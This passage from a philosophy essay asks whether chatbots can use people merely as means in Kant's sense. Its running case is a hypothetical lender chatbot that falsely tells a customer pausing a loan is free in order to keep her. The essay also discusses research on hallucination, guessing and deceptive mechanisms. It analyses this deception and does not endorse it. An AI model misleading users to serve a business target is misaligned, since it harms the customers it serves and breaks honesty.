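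Their argument from the categorical imperative is that machines follow hypothetical imperatives, commands of the form "if you want this, do that". Programmers write these commands into machines to please users. Even the categorical imperative would become hypothetical once a programmer encoded it as a way of reaching some set of goals. But the false promiser also follows a hypothetical imperative, "if you want money and can't repay it, promise to repay it anyway". A machine that really followed such commands would want something, and so would come close to having a maxim like his.

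The answer then depends on whose goals they are. Manna and Nath base theirs on freedom, arguing that humans can resist their impulses and choose, while an AI system can't go beyond its programming. This doesn't describe a language model very well, since nobody writes its replies and, in the training case, nobody chose the habit behind them. But the model still isn't free, because a habit that comes from training is no more self-chosen than a rule that a programmer typed in. Picking the next word partly at random doesn't make the model free either, as Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*.

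A more serious difficulty is that Kant thinks human actions have natural causes as well. As Manna and Nath explain, he places freedom alongside the causal order of nature, as a second kind of causality that experience never reveals. Finding only causes inside a machine therefore doesn't distinguish it from a human brain. Kant treats people as free because they cannot act except under the idea that they are free (4:448). He extends this to every rational being with a will, and Manna and Nath concede in a note that he doesn't limit moral agency to humans in principle. So we would need to know whether a machine ever decides anything under that idea, and the fact that it runs on a program doesn't settle this.

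The American philosopher Thomas Powers took a more favourable view in a 2006 paper on the prospects for a "Kantian machine". He thought Kant's test of universal law was a good candidate for programming because deriving duties from it requires no special moral intuition. He later added that such a machine would never suffer from weakness of will. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, reply that such a machine would lack what makes an agent moral for Kant. A moral agent feels the pull of inclination and chooses the law over it, and a machine that is never tempted makes no such choice. They cite Ryan Tonkens, who argued in 2009 that for Kant only beings who can violate the moral law are moral agents.

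This argument rests on inclination, and Kant's texts give it mixed support. He describes a "holy will" that has no contrary inclinations and to which the word "ought" doesn't apply, but he still calls it a will. In the *Groundwork* (4:439) he even speaks of its maxims, which necessarily agree with the moral law. Later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:79), he says that the concept of a maxim applies only to finite beings, whose choices don't agree with the law automatically. Chakraborty and Bhuyan can appeal to the later passage. Their argument applies awkwardly to Maya, though, because it fits a machine that follows its rules perfectly, and the lender's chatbot in the target case doesn't. The target and the true fee schedule push its reply in opposite directions, which at least outwardly resembles temptation. Chakraborty and Bhuyan would presumably answer that two conflicting inputs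 are not a conflict *for* anybody, but that answer rests on the chatbot's having no point of view rather than on its lack of inclinations.

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson propose that neural networks should supply a machine with facts, which it would then use in moral tests written in formal logic. The machine would test an "action plan", which consists of an action and the conditions that the agent takes to justify it. This is much like a maxim, though it doesn't list the end separately. A plan passes their generalization test if the agent can rationally believe that it could carry out the plan in a world where everyone has the same plan. A watch thief's plan fails because shops in such a world would have tightened their security.

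McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that the tests assume the abilities they are meant to provide. To apply them, a machine would need to grasp what it is rational to believe and what people regard as justifying an action. McDonald also argues that the tests permit actions that Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids. Suppose that everyone owns a self-driving car and agrees that in an unavoidable crash the car may swerve into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than passengers. The policy passes the tests, yet it uses bystanders merely as means to save the passengers. Recognizing this requires what McDonald calls ethical insight, because an object-recognition program could learn to tell humans from everything else without having the moral idea of a person.

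McDonald's argument, unlike the argument from freedom, is partly about the technology of 2022, so it can lose force as systems improve. Later models can discuss persons, reasons and rational belief at length, though whether this amounts to insight is disputed. The argument also has limited bearing on maxims, since many swindlers have maxims but lack ethical insight. Judgement matters more at an earlier stage, because an agent must see that what she is about to do would be a lie, or a promise, before she can have a maxim about lying or promising.

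### An equivalent of practical judgement

In *Kantian Deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) concedes that AI systems aren't moral agents. When banking software overpays someone, or a sniffer dog misses a packet of drugs, the result may matter morally, but nobody blames the software or the dog. She proposes that AI systems could still form maxims and test them against Kant's formula of universal law, as a child can tell the truth consistently by copying her parents before she understands why honesty matters.

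A standard objection to Kant is that his formula tests maxims but gives no method for forming them. In Sanwoolu's example, an agent has promised to give Toby $5,000. She starts from the maxim of always keeping promises, then notices that Toby extracted this promise under duress. She revises the maxim to permit breaking promises made under duress and tests the new version. On the readings of Kant that Sanwoolu adopts, the agent uses practical judgement to move between the general rule and the particular case.

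Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, do something functionally equivalent. A transformer weighs each word against the others, so it can treat "lies" differently in "speak no lies" and "he lies down". She compares this to the way judgement places a particular case under the right universal. She also told Gemini, Google's chatbot, that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for his maxim. Gemini gave the maxim of using the oven even though it wastes energy and resources. Asked for others, it offered one in which Harry couldn't afford a better oven, and one in which he would use it just this once and work towards a more sustainable solution. Sanwoolu thinks the version about money shows sensitivity to a morally relevant fact. She adds that it is a simulation, and that Gemini objected to the maxims mostly because of bad consequences,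 whereas Kant would look for a contradiction in what Harry wills.

One exchange about an oven is weak evidence, though more examples would probably be easy to collect. The comparison with judgement is even weaker. Sorting a word by its context puts a particular under a universal, but so does a machine that sorts coins by size. Sanwoolu mainly needs to establish the step from such sorting to noticing what matters morally in a situation.

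Even if the step succeeds, the maxims in the experiment are Harry's, not Gemini's, just as a crime writer can compose a murderer's maxim without having it. A maxim makes its holder a user of persons only if it lies behind what the holder does to someone. Suppose, then, that the lender carelessly builds its chatbot on Sanwoolu's plan. Before each reply, the system generates a maxim, runs a faulty test on it and answers accordingly. In Maya's case it generates "When a customer may leave, I will tell her that pausing is free, in order to keep her", the maxim passes the test, and the chatbot gives her the false reply.

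This system comes much closer to meeting Kleingeld's first clause than the original chatbot does, because its reply comes from written reasoning in which Maya serves an end. Sanwoolu would still not hold it responsible. She thinks machines can be agents of a kind, but that they act on rules and patterns that others supplied and have no will of their own. She offers a functional equivalent of judgement, the faculty that decides what falls under which rule, but no equivalent of the will, which makes one rule rather than another the rule to act on. She chose the formula of universal law partly to avoid the demands that Kant's other formulas make on the will. It isn't clear that she avoids them, since this formula depends on what an agent "can will".

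### Principles supplied by instinct or by an observer

On Korsgaard's view, animals can have principles without choosing them. She thinks a cat that chases a mouse is acting, and that its instincts serve as its principles because they settle which features of its surroundings call for which response. Humans, unlike other animals, are aware of the grounds on which they are inclined to act. A person can ask whether those grounds are good enough, and so has to decide on principles for herself.

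Korsgaard connects an animal's instincts with its own life, which they help it to maintain. One could say that training gives a chatbot instincts too, most plausibly in the training case, where it has a habit of reassuring customers without a target in its instructions. But that habit maintains the lender's business, and the chatbot is no worse off when Maya leaves.

Suppose we overlook that difference. A cat that has already eaten may cry at the door until its owner feeds it again. He serves the cat's purpose, so in a fair sense the cat uses him, but nobody thinks the cat violates the Formula of Humanity. An agent with instinctive principles could likewise use people as means, and we still wouldn't say it did wrong. Maya could then say that she was used, but she would have little of the complaint that normally goes with being used.

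The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the matter depend less on what is inside the system. We take what he called the intentional stance when we predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If this works reliably, he thought, there is little further question whether the beliefs and desires are real. People often take this stance towards chatbots. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using one software tool when he is using another. The explanation is useful because it leads him to correct the prompt. The stance also works well in the target case. If we assume that the chatbot wants to keep Maya and believes that the true fee would drive her away, we can predict the false reply and what happens when the engineers change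 the target.

According to the same paper, the stance becomes harder to apply because a change of context easily alters a model's apparent beliefs, and because models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Perhaps the chatbot is only playing a salesman who wants to keep Maya. That is a weak excuse because Maya pays the fee with real money, whereas an actor who swindles another character on stage uses nobody.

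For a Kantian, the intentional stance is too permissive. It applies, if not very usefully, to a thermostat that "wants" the room at 20 degrees, and nobody would say that a thermostat uses a person. Keshet rejects the stance as a basis for agency on stricter grounds. He argues that a model's outputs have only derived intentionality, meaning that they are about something only through people, as a printed page is through its writers and readers. He also argues that the model doesn't own its outputs as commitments. This second point is especially relevant to false promises, because a promise is a commitment and the borrower's wrong lies in making one that he doesn't mean to honour. Keshet's conclusion depends on the distinction between derived and intrinsic intentionality, which philosophers who think that a mind is whatever plays the right functional role won't accept.

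### Intention as a causal pattern

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to check for it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports no consensus on a definition, and a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell". Many definitions treat an intention as a goal that the agent keeps pursuing.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff gave a definition of intention in 1990. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if she wants the outcome, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to do whatever earns it a higher numerical reward. If the reward is for a particular outcome, one can plausibly say that the program desires it. Belief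 is harder to attribute, since many such programs have no model of what their actions lead to and only repeat what has earned reward. Maya's training case is roughly like this. The training rewarded keeping customers, but the chatbot may contain nothing that connects a particular falsehood with a customer's decision to stay.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention through the reasons for which an agent chooses, using diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. Two conditions in these diagrams have to hold before an agent can intend an outcome:

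- its decision can influence the outcome (*D → I*), and
- the outcome can influence its utility, the quantity that it is trying to increase (*I → U*).

In the target case, the decision is what to put on the screen about the fee, and the utility is the number of customers kept. The arrows from the reply to Maya's belief, and from there to her staying and to the fee, are the same as in the equations for Bentzen and Lindner's definitions. The utility at the end of one path is new:

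- *reply → Maya believes pausing is free → Maya stays → customers kept*

Maya's staying meets both conditions, and so does her false belief, which lies on the path from the reply to the target. The belief would be an instrumental goal, which the system aims at for the sake of something else. The reply also causes Maya to pay the fee, but her payment doesn't affect the number of customers kept, at least until she gets angry and closes her account. By these conditions, the chatbot can intend to deceive her but not to take her money. That seems a fair description of the case, and many human salesmen seem to have the same intentions.

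The diagram alone doesn't show that the chatbot intended anything, because we could draw the same arrows for a conversation in which it gave the true fee. We also need to know that the reply was false *because* a false belief would serve the target, and the engineers' reruns are good evidence of that. In the error case, nothing that selects the reply depends on whether Maya stays, so the second condition fails. In the instruction case, the pattern fits the manager better than the chatbot. He decided to write the line, Maya's belief followed from it, and the retention figures mattered to him.

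However, someone has to choose what to enter as the utility, and the conditions don't require that it belong to the system in any deeper sense. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves the word "agency" for behaviour driven by the system's own objective. This doesn't require consciousness or free will, but the objective must organize the behaviour, not just be a convenient way to describe it. If an experimenter puts a deceptive objective into a model's input, that input explains the deception without supposing that the model has an objective of its own. By this standard, the target case shows a deceptive mechanism but not agency, because the lender supplied the target.

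An objective's origin can hardly settle whether a system has it as an end, though. Suppose a human clerk does the chatbot's job and misstates the fee to meet a customer-retention target set by his manager. He plainly uses Maya, even though the target came from someone else. The target is also his end because he adopted it, perhaps for the bonus, when he could have refused it or met it honestly. Kant's remark that "I can only make something an end to myself" concerns adopting an end, and doesn't require that the end originate with the person who adopts it. So to show that the chatbot has ends in Kant's sense, one would have to find something in it that corresponds to adopting the target. The causal diagram doesn't represent this step, and it would look the same for the clerk.

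### Whether a goal is enough to treat someone merely as a means

Some philosophers describe machines as treating people merely as means. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) makes this criticism of a design that the computer scientist Stuart Russell favours. Russell thinks it dangerous to give a capable machine fixed objectives. In his view, it should instead learn what people want by observing them, and remain uncertain about it, so that it has a reason to ask before acting. This approach equates what people want with the satisfaction of their preferences over whole future lives.

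Wright imagines someone who refuses a medical treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. A machine built to satisfy preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. If she had strong preferences against manipulation, it would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. Even while helping her overcome the fear, it would value her choice only because the choice leads to her overall good. Wright concludes that the machine would treat her rational agency "merely as a means toward its ends". A machine modelled on Kant's view of persons would first respect her decision, and then help her with the fear.

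To treat her choice as a means, the machine needs a goal, and it has one, her overall good. Treating her merely as a means requires more. On Kleingeld's account, it requires an agent who could have made the use depend on consent as a matter of moral principle. Parfit's definition requires a way of regarding someone. Wright's wording concerns what the machine would regard as valuable, so the charge seems to presuppose something like an attitude. Yet in a note Wright denies that machines can freely choose which incentive to take as their reason for acting. According to the note, they always follow whichever incentive best satisfies the performance measures people have programmed into them. It is hard to see how such a machine could have ends of its own to which it subordinates anybody.

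The charge makes better sense as a criticism of the design. Engineers who build a machine on this model give a person's choice no weight except as a route to her welfare, so the machine will steer her whenever steering scores better. This can be true of a machine with no attitudes, and the fault can't be found by looking at the machine's goals alone. Bentzen and Lindner's definitions permit the false statement if the competitor's loan has a ruinous clause, but Wright's criticism still applies, since the falsehood bypasses Maya's decision in order to benefit her. She could fairly object to the people who built such a system, whatever she ought to think about the system itself.

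### Written principles

A chatbot's instructions often include sentences that look like maxims, such as "Keep as many customers as possible" or "Never mislead a customer about charges". Some models also write out their reasoning before they reply. In the target case, that text might include "If she learns about the fee she will leave, so I will say that pausing is free", which has the act, circumstance and end that Kant's formula calls for. But writing a sentence in this form may not mean that the system has a maxim.

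Kant didn't allow us to infer even a person's maxim from their words or thoughts. Mandle's shopkeeper may consider his reasons, be struck by how wrong it would be to cheat a child, charge the fair price and feel pleased with himself, and still be mistaken about the maxim he acted on. Mandle also describes a woman who sincerely resolves to be generous. If she never helps anyone, she hasn't adopted the maxim, whatever she says or believes. Words and thoughts are evidence of a maxim, but we have to check them against conduct.

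We can check a model's written reasoning in the same way. If engineers delete the sentence about Maya's leaving and the false reply still appears, the sentence was probably commentary. If the reply becomes accurate, the sentence was helping to produce it. In the instruction case, a line in the instructions easily passes this check because the falsehood depends on what the manager wrote. But the principle there is the manager's, just as a script belongs to the firm that wrote it and not to the telephone that carries it.

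The telephone comparison leaves something out. Kant distinguishes acting on the representation of a law from merely conforming to one (4:412), and a written instruction is a representation of a rule on which the model's output depends. A stone has nothing comparable. A model can also apply the instruction to questions its writer never foresaw, which a telephone can't do. So Kant's phrase, taken alone, doesn't exclude chatbots as clearly as people sometimes assume. If anything excludes them, it is the further demand that the agent give the law to itself, and following a rule because it appears in the input doesn't meet that demand.

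Suppose a developer trains a system to write its own principles, compare them with its past replies and drop the ones it can't defend, and its later conduct follows the revisions even in unfamiliar situations. None of the four versions of the lender's chatbot is like this. Mandle asks for a capacity to reflect on one's actions and determine one's maxims, and such a system would show the outward signs of that capacity about as well as many people do. Anyone who thinks the capacity consists in what a system can do would have little reason to deny that it has maxims or that it could use Maya. Manna and Nath would still deny both, and so would Keshet, because they require freedom or intrinsic intentionality. It is unclear what conduct could establish that a machine, or a person, has either of those.

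## Lies, hallucinations and indifference to truth

Maya could say more simply that the chatbot lied to her. If it did, she has a good case that it used her, since Kant's own example of using someone merely as a means is a lying promise. But on the definition philosophers most often start from, a liar believes that his statement is false and intends the hearer to believe it. A clerk who reads out last year's fee schedule by mistake would cost Maya just as much money, but he isn't lying, because he believes what he reads.

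### What Kant counts as a lie

Kant defines lying in two works of 1797. In *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, which concerns what people owe one another by right, he defines a lie as an intentionally untrue declaration to another person (8:426). Lawyers of his day added that a lie must harm somebody, but Kant drops this condition because he thinks every lie harms humanity in general, by making declarations less believable and so undermining contracts. For Kant, someone who makes a declaration invites the hearer to take it as what the speaker really thinks. Elsewhere he asks whether closing a letter with "your obedient servant" is a lie, and remarks that this deceives nobody.

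In the essay's example, a murderer comes to the door and asks whether your friend is hiding inside. Kant holds that you may not lie even then. If you tell the truth and your friend suffers for it, Kant calls the harm an accident (*casus*) rather than your free deed, and he distinguishes harming someone from wronging him. Few readers accept his verdict, but the distinction applies to Maya's case, since her loss doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged her.

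The *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:429–430) treats lying as a breach of a duty to oneself and defines it more broadly, as any intentional untruth in expressing one's thoughts, whether or not it harms anyone. A man can even lie to himself, for example by flattering himself that he believes in God when he only fears punishment. In both works, the test is whether the speaker's words match his thoughts, so the clerk with the old schedule is truthful although he is wrong about the fee. A clerk who means to mislead Maya, but misremembers the fee and accidentally gives her the right figure, is lying.

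In the same passage, Kant writes that a human being may not use himself as a mere means, a "speaking machine", as if his speech had no inner end of communicating his thoughts. The liar treats his own power of speech much as the borrower treats the lender. WIST (2014), a collection of quotations, has Mary Gregor's translation of the lines leading up to this remark, in which the liar becomes "a mere deceptive appearance of man, not man himself". Kant adds that the liar has even less worth than a thing, because a thing can at least be of service. Kant's speaking machine is therefore a person who betrays his own capacity to communicate thoughts. A chatbot that outputs sentences with no thoughts behind them has no such capacity to betray, and by Kant's ranking it is worth more than the liar because it can still be useful.

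Sorensen and Proops (2024), in *How to lie to God*, argue that Kant changed his mind about whether a liar must intend to deceive. For most of his career he agreed with Augustine that this intention was necessary. Eventually he sided with Thomas Aquinas, who rejected the requirement and followed Aristotle in explaining lying by the purpose of speech. On this view, someone who deliberately states the contrary of what he thinks is lying even if he has no hope of deceiving anybody. Sorensen and Proops consider this an improvement because it allows for lies to God, whom nobody can deceive. They suggest that Kant believed he had told such lies in his youth.

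The change would make it easier to accuse a machine of lying, since the accuser would no longer have to show that it intended to deceive anyone. She would still have to show that it had thoughts and deliberately contradicted them. In the error case, she would have little evidence of this, because the lender's staff never attached the fee schedule. In the target case, the chatbot's instructions included the true fee, but a system doesn't necessarily think what is written in a document it can draw on.

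Calling a false statement a lie credits the speaker with a settled view that the statement hides. Proops and Sorensen, in *De-stigmatizing the Exegetical Attribution of Lies*, regard this as a form of charity. They argue that Kant lied in his scholarly work, including the *Critique of Pure Reason*, and compare this reading to treating Hume's pious remarks as lies, which is kinder than treating them as clumsy inconsistencies. Whether a chatbot deserves the same credit depends partly on how it produces false sentences.

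### How pretraining produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain mathematically why errors like the one in the error case occur. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They begin with pretraining, when a program adjusts the network to fit a large store of text. They show that a network that fits its text well should still be expected to produce falsehoods, even if every sentence in the store is true.

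The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of statements in which half are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods, picked at random. A language model can sort this pile if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly is giving too much probability to falsehoods or too little to truths, and this shows up as false statements when it generates text. The result is an inequality:

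*err ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ*

*err* is the probability that the model's output is false, and *e* is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible-sounding valid and false replies, so the fraction is small when false replies far outnumber valid ones. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would fit the text better.

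Suppose users ask the model for people's birthdays. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 15% of birthday statements and δ is 0.02, at least about 27% of its replies will be false (0.30 − 0.0055 − 0.02).

Models have trouble telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. They seldom misspell words, because spelling has regularities, but a person's name doesn't reveal her birthday. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things that appeared only once in a sample to estimate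 how much the sample had missed. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

A lender's fee for pausing a loan is more like a birthday than a spelling, because general patterns don't reliably predict it. Many loan pages describe free pauses, so the model in the error case may have had a pattern to follow, but that pattern didn't hold for Maya's lender.

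Some errors have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", although it has only one. A related model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly, so the error came from the model rather than from a missing fact. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text.

None of this makes false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about their paper, says that language models will never be right about everything, because some questions have no available answer, but that they can decline to answer those questions.

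### Why guessing pays

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, some errors survive because of how researchers score the tests they use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked each answer either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though its scale may still rate an admission of ignorance below a decent answer that contains hallucinations.

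Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing the lender's fee correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so it is better to say "I don't know."

| Chance of being right | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if errors cost 3 points |
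|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

In general, if a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, though the paper by Kalai and colleagues gives 2, which must be a slip. Kalai and colleagues propose that the usual tests adopt penalties like these and state them in the instructions, as some school exams do. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a study that put such rules into the prompts of 11 leading models. In one version, a wrong answer lost 100 points, so a model that maximized its expected score, as the prompt asked, would answer only when it was more than 99% likely to be right.

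The argument shows what would maximize a test score, but not how many of a model's false answers result from the scoring, and developers don't train directly on every test they report. Experiments that change the reward give more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports training models on questions with checkable answers while giving some reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. So the scoring influences how much models guess, although it may not be the main reason for the guesses that remain.

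In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it guesses. They gave ten fairly small models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. A model scores every possible opening before it outputs anything. The researchers took the highest score for any opening that leads into an answer and subtracted the highest score for an opening such as "Unsure". A positive difference meant the model was leaning towards answering, and the sign matched what the model then did about 98% of the time.

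The difference tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. Nguyen and colleagues then turned parts of each network up and down and found that typically about 5% of the components mattered. Some of these, in the earlier layers, push the model towards answering, while others in later layers push against it, often too weakly to change the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

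### Hallucination and confabulation

The word "hallucination" suggests someone who sees things that aren't there. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of language models differ fundamentally from this. A model also produces its true and false sentences by the same process, whereas a hallucinating person's perception has gone wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether a hallucination has to be false. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala contains no notion of truth apart from the documents that a model learns from. On this definition, a model that learns from Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, so even a true statement counts if Wikipedia lacks it. If the chatbot had copied the false claim about pausing from an old page in its training text, it would not have hallucinated in this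 sense, but Maya would have lost the same money. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods, which is closer to what worries her.

Some writers prefer "confabulation", a term from psychology for how patients with memory loss fill the gaps with invented memories that they believe. Unlike "hallucination", it doesn't imply perception, but it still implies a speaker who is trying to remember. The word also has a narrower meaning in computer science. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a model confabulates when it answers without enough knowledge and gives arbitrary or incompatible answers if the question is repeated, as with the three birthdays.

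One could test the lender's chatbot this way by rerunning Maya's question ten times in the error case. If the answers included "free", "£5" and "free for the first month", the system would have no stable answer for the reply to misreport. Ten identical replies would prove less, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1929–2023) distinguished bullshit from both honest speech and lying. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. A typical bullshitter is a student who hasn't done the reading and talks in order to sound knowledgeable. Frankfurt mostly describes bullshit by this lack of concern for truth, but in places he adds that the bullshitter misleads people about what he is up to.

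In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow distinguish two kinds of bullshit. As Wyatt summarizes it in *Output first*, bullshit is any utterance by a speaker who is indifferent to its truth. It is *hard* bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead people about his agenda, and *soft* bullshit if he does not.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design shows what they are, and its makers designed it to produce text that seems human and convincing, not accurate text. It is often right, but so are many human bullshitters, since a few accurate details help to convince people.

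Hicks and his colleagues make a more tentative case for hard bullshit. Developers in effect select a program for imitating human speech, and some philosophers think that a function acquired through selection resembles a purpose. Hicks and his colleagues also appeal to Dennett's intentional stance. They think we predict ChatGPT better by supposing that it wants to pass for an ordinary speaker than by supposing that it wants to inform us. If it does want to pass for one, it misleads us about what it is doing, as Frankfurt's stricter account requires. They concede that this depends on controversial views about minds.

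The argument for soft bullshit seems to prove too much. A rock has no intention of conveying truths either, yet nobody thinks rocks are bullshitters. Hicks and his colleagues raise this example themselves and answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to make assertions independently of its designers and users. That difference is real, but it concerns output, and once the argument relies on it, the program's supposed indifference adds very little.

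Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), whose reply Wyatt reports, conclude that we should define a model's bullshit by flaws in its output, such as falsity, exaggeration and shallowness. They point out that models with extra training for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. They also object to the comparison with people, because a human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, whereas it is highly contentious whether a model could ever care. They want an account on which only some of a model's output is bullshit. Wyatt got two chatbot replies that both count as bullshit on the Glasgow account. When he asked ChatGPT for five articles on theories of truth, it listed five that don't exist. When he asked Claude to criticize a draft of his, it found real flaws.

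On Wyatt's own definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. Maya wanted to know what pausing would cost, and the reply didn't help her find out, so it was bullshit. But the same is true in all four versions of her story, including the one in which a manager deliberately wrote the falsehood, and it is true of what the honest clerk with the old schedule said. Wyatt's definition covers the reply Maya received, but it abandons Frankfurt's contrast between the liar and the bullshitter, from which we learned something about the speaker.

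Wyatt treats bullshitting separately from bullshit, as running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. On this account, a chatbot that usually gets fees right isn't bullshitting, even when it gives Maya a bullshit answer.

He also allows that a more sophisticated version of the Glasgow account might answer some of the objections. One possibility is to treat indifference as insensitivity, and ask whether the reply would have changed if the facts had been different. The lender's engineers could test this by changing the fee and rerunning the conversation. In the error case, the reply would stay the same whatever the lender charged, because the chatbot has no schedule to consult. In the target case, the result might depend on the target. If the target was keeping customers, the reply might be "free" whatever the schedule contained, which looks like bullshit. If the target was reducing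 paused loans, the exaggerated figure might rise whenever the engineers raised the real one, and then the falsehood would depend on the truth, as a liar's does. This version can distinguish some replies from others without any claim about what a model cares about. But because it makes no such claim, the insensitivity it detects isn't much of a fault in a speaker, since even a printed price list is insensitive to changes in price.

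### Training for approval

The scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize gives a point for a right answer, so a system that aims at a high score has reason to guess as accurately as it can but no reason to reveal that it is guessing. Because this scoring rewards true answers, Frankfurt's description of indifference to truth fits better where the reward is people's approval.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that this kind of training teaches models to sound confident whether or not they have any justification. Human raters tend to prefer a full, polished reply to one that admits uncertainty, so the training favours confident replies. In one example, a user asks a chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it replies that it is 3:47 pm. It apologizes and withdraws the answer only when the user points out that it has no access to a clock. Despite the title, DeVilling calls this structural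 indifference to truth rather than deception, because the system has no intentions.

DeVilling also separates a model's probabilities from its manner of speaking. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its probabilities are exactly accurate. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", a user who trusts them all will be wrong 15 times without warning. This is closer to Kant's idea of untruthfulness than an ordinary mistake is, since the words express a certainty that nothing in the model corresponds to. It would be untruthfulness only if the probabilities were something like the model's own degree of conviction, and DeVilling doesn't think that models have beliefs.

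This preprint offers fairly thin evidence for DeVilling's claim that truth has no effect on the reward. It includes a few transcripts and a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' replies, although nobody had separately checked their accuracy. That shows that people can approve of answers without verifying them, but not that truth has no effect. Raters presumably mark down the errors they notice, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. More plausibly, approval rewards truth weakly, and least where raters can't check it.

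The difference between approval and an answer key matters for Maya. An answer key awards the point whether or not anyone believes the reply, but a rater may approve of a false reply because he believes it, so training on approval can reinforce falsehoods that people find believable. The training case works the same way, with the customer's decision to stay replacing the rater's approval. It doesn't follow that the resulting system aims at anybody's belief, and researchers have to run experiments to find out whether models mislead people in pursuit of a goal.

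### What is missing in the error case

In the error case, the chatbot's words don't contradict any view of its own about the fee, and nothing selected them in order to make Maya believe something. So the reply isn't a lie on the usual definition or on either of Kant's, even if Kant did stop requiring an intention to deceive. The chatbot also didn't use her on Kerstein's account, which requires an end that her participation contributes to. Scoring may have rewarded guesses during training, but the chatbot had no score to win when she asked her question. The training explains why the model tends to guess, but it doesn't supply a purpose.

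The findings of Nguyen and colleagues are the best reason to doubt this. Suppose the engineers discovered that signals inside the model had marked Maya's question as unanswerable, and that it answered anyway. A person who did that would be bluffing. He would misreport his own state of mind by presenting a guess as knowledge, which is close to lying in Kant's sense. But the signal in these experiments is a statistical difference that researchers can detect by comparing many questions. It influences the output, as many other things in the network do, and that alone doesn't make it the model's awareness that it doesn't know. Even a real bluff would not amount to using Maya unless it served some end that involved her. A man who bluffs about the way to the station because he hates to admit ignorance may use the tourist to protect his pride, but it is hard to name anything the chatbot was protecting.

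Calling the chatbot indifferent to the truth avoids these problems only if indifference is just a lack of concern. When we criticize a person for indifference, we mean more than that. A juror who is indifferent to the evidence could pay attention to it and has reason to, but doesn't bother. If the chatbot can't care about anything, it can't be indifferent in the way the juror is. If it can care about some things, we would need to find out whether truth is one of them, and one false sentence about a fee is poor evidence either way.

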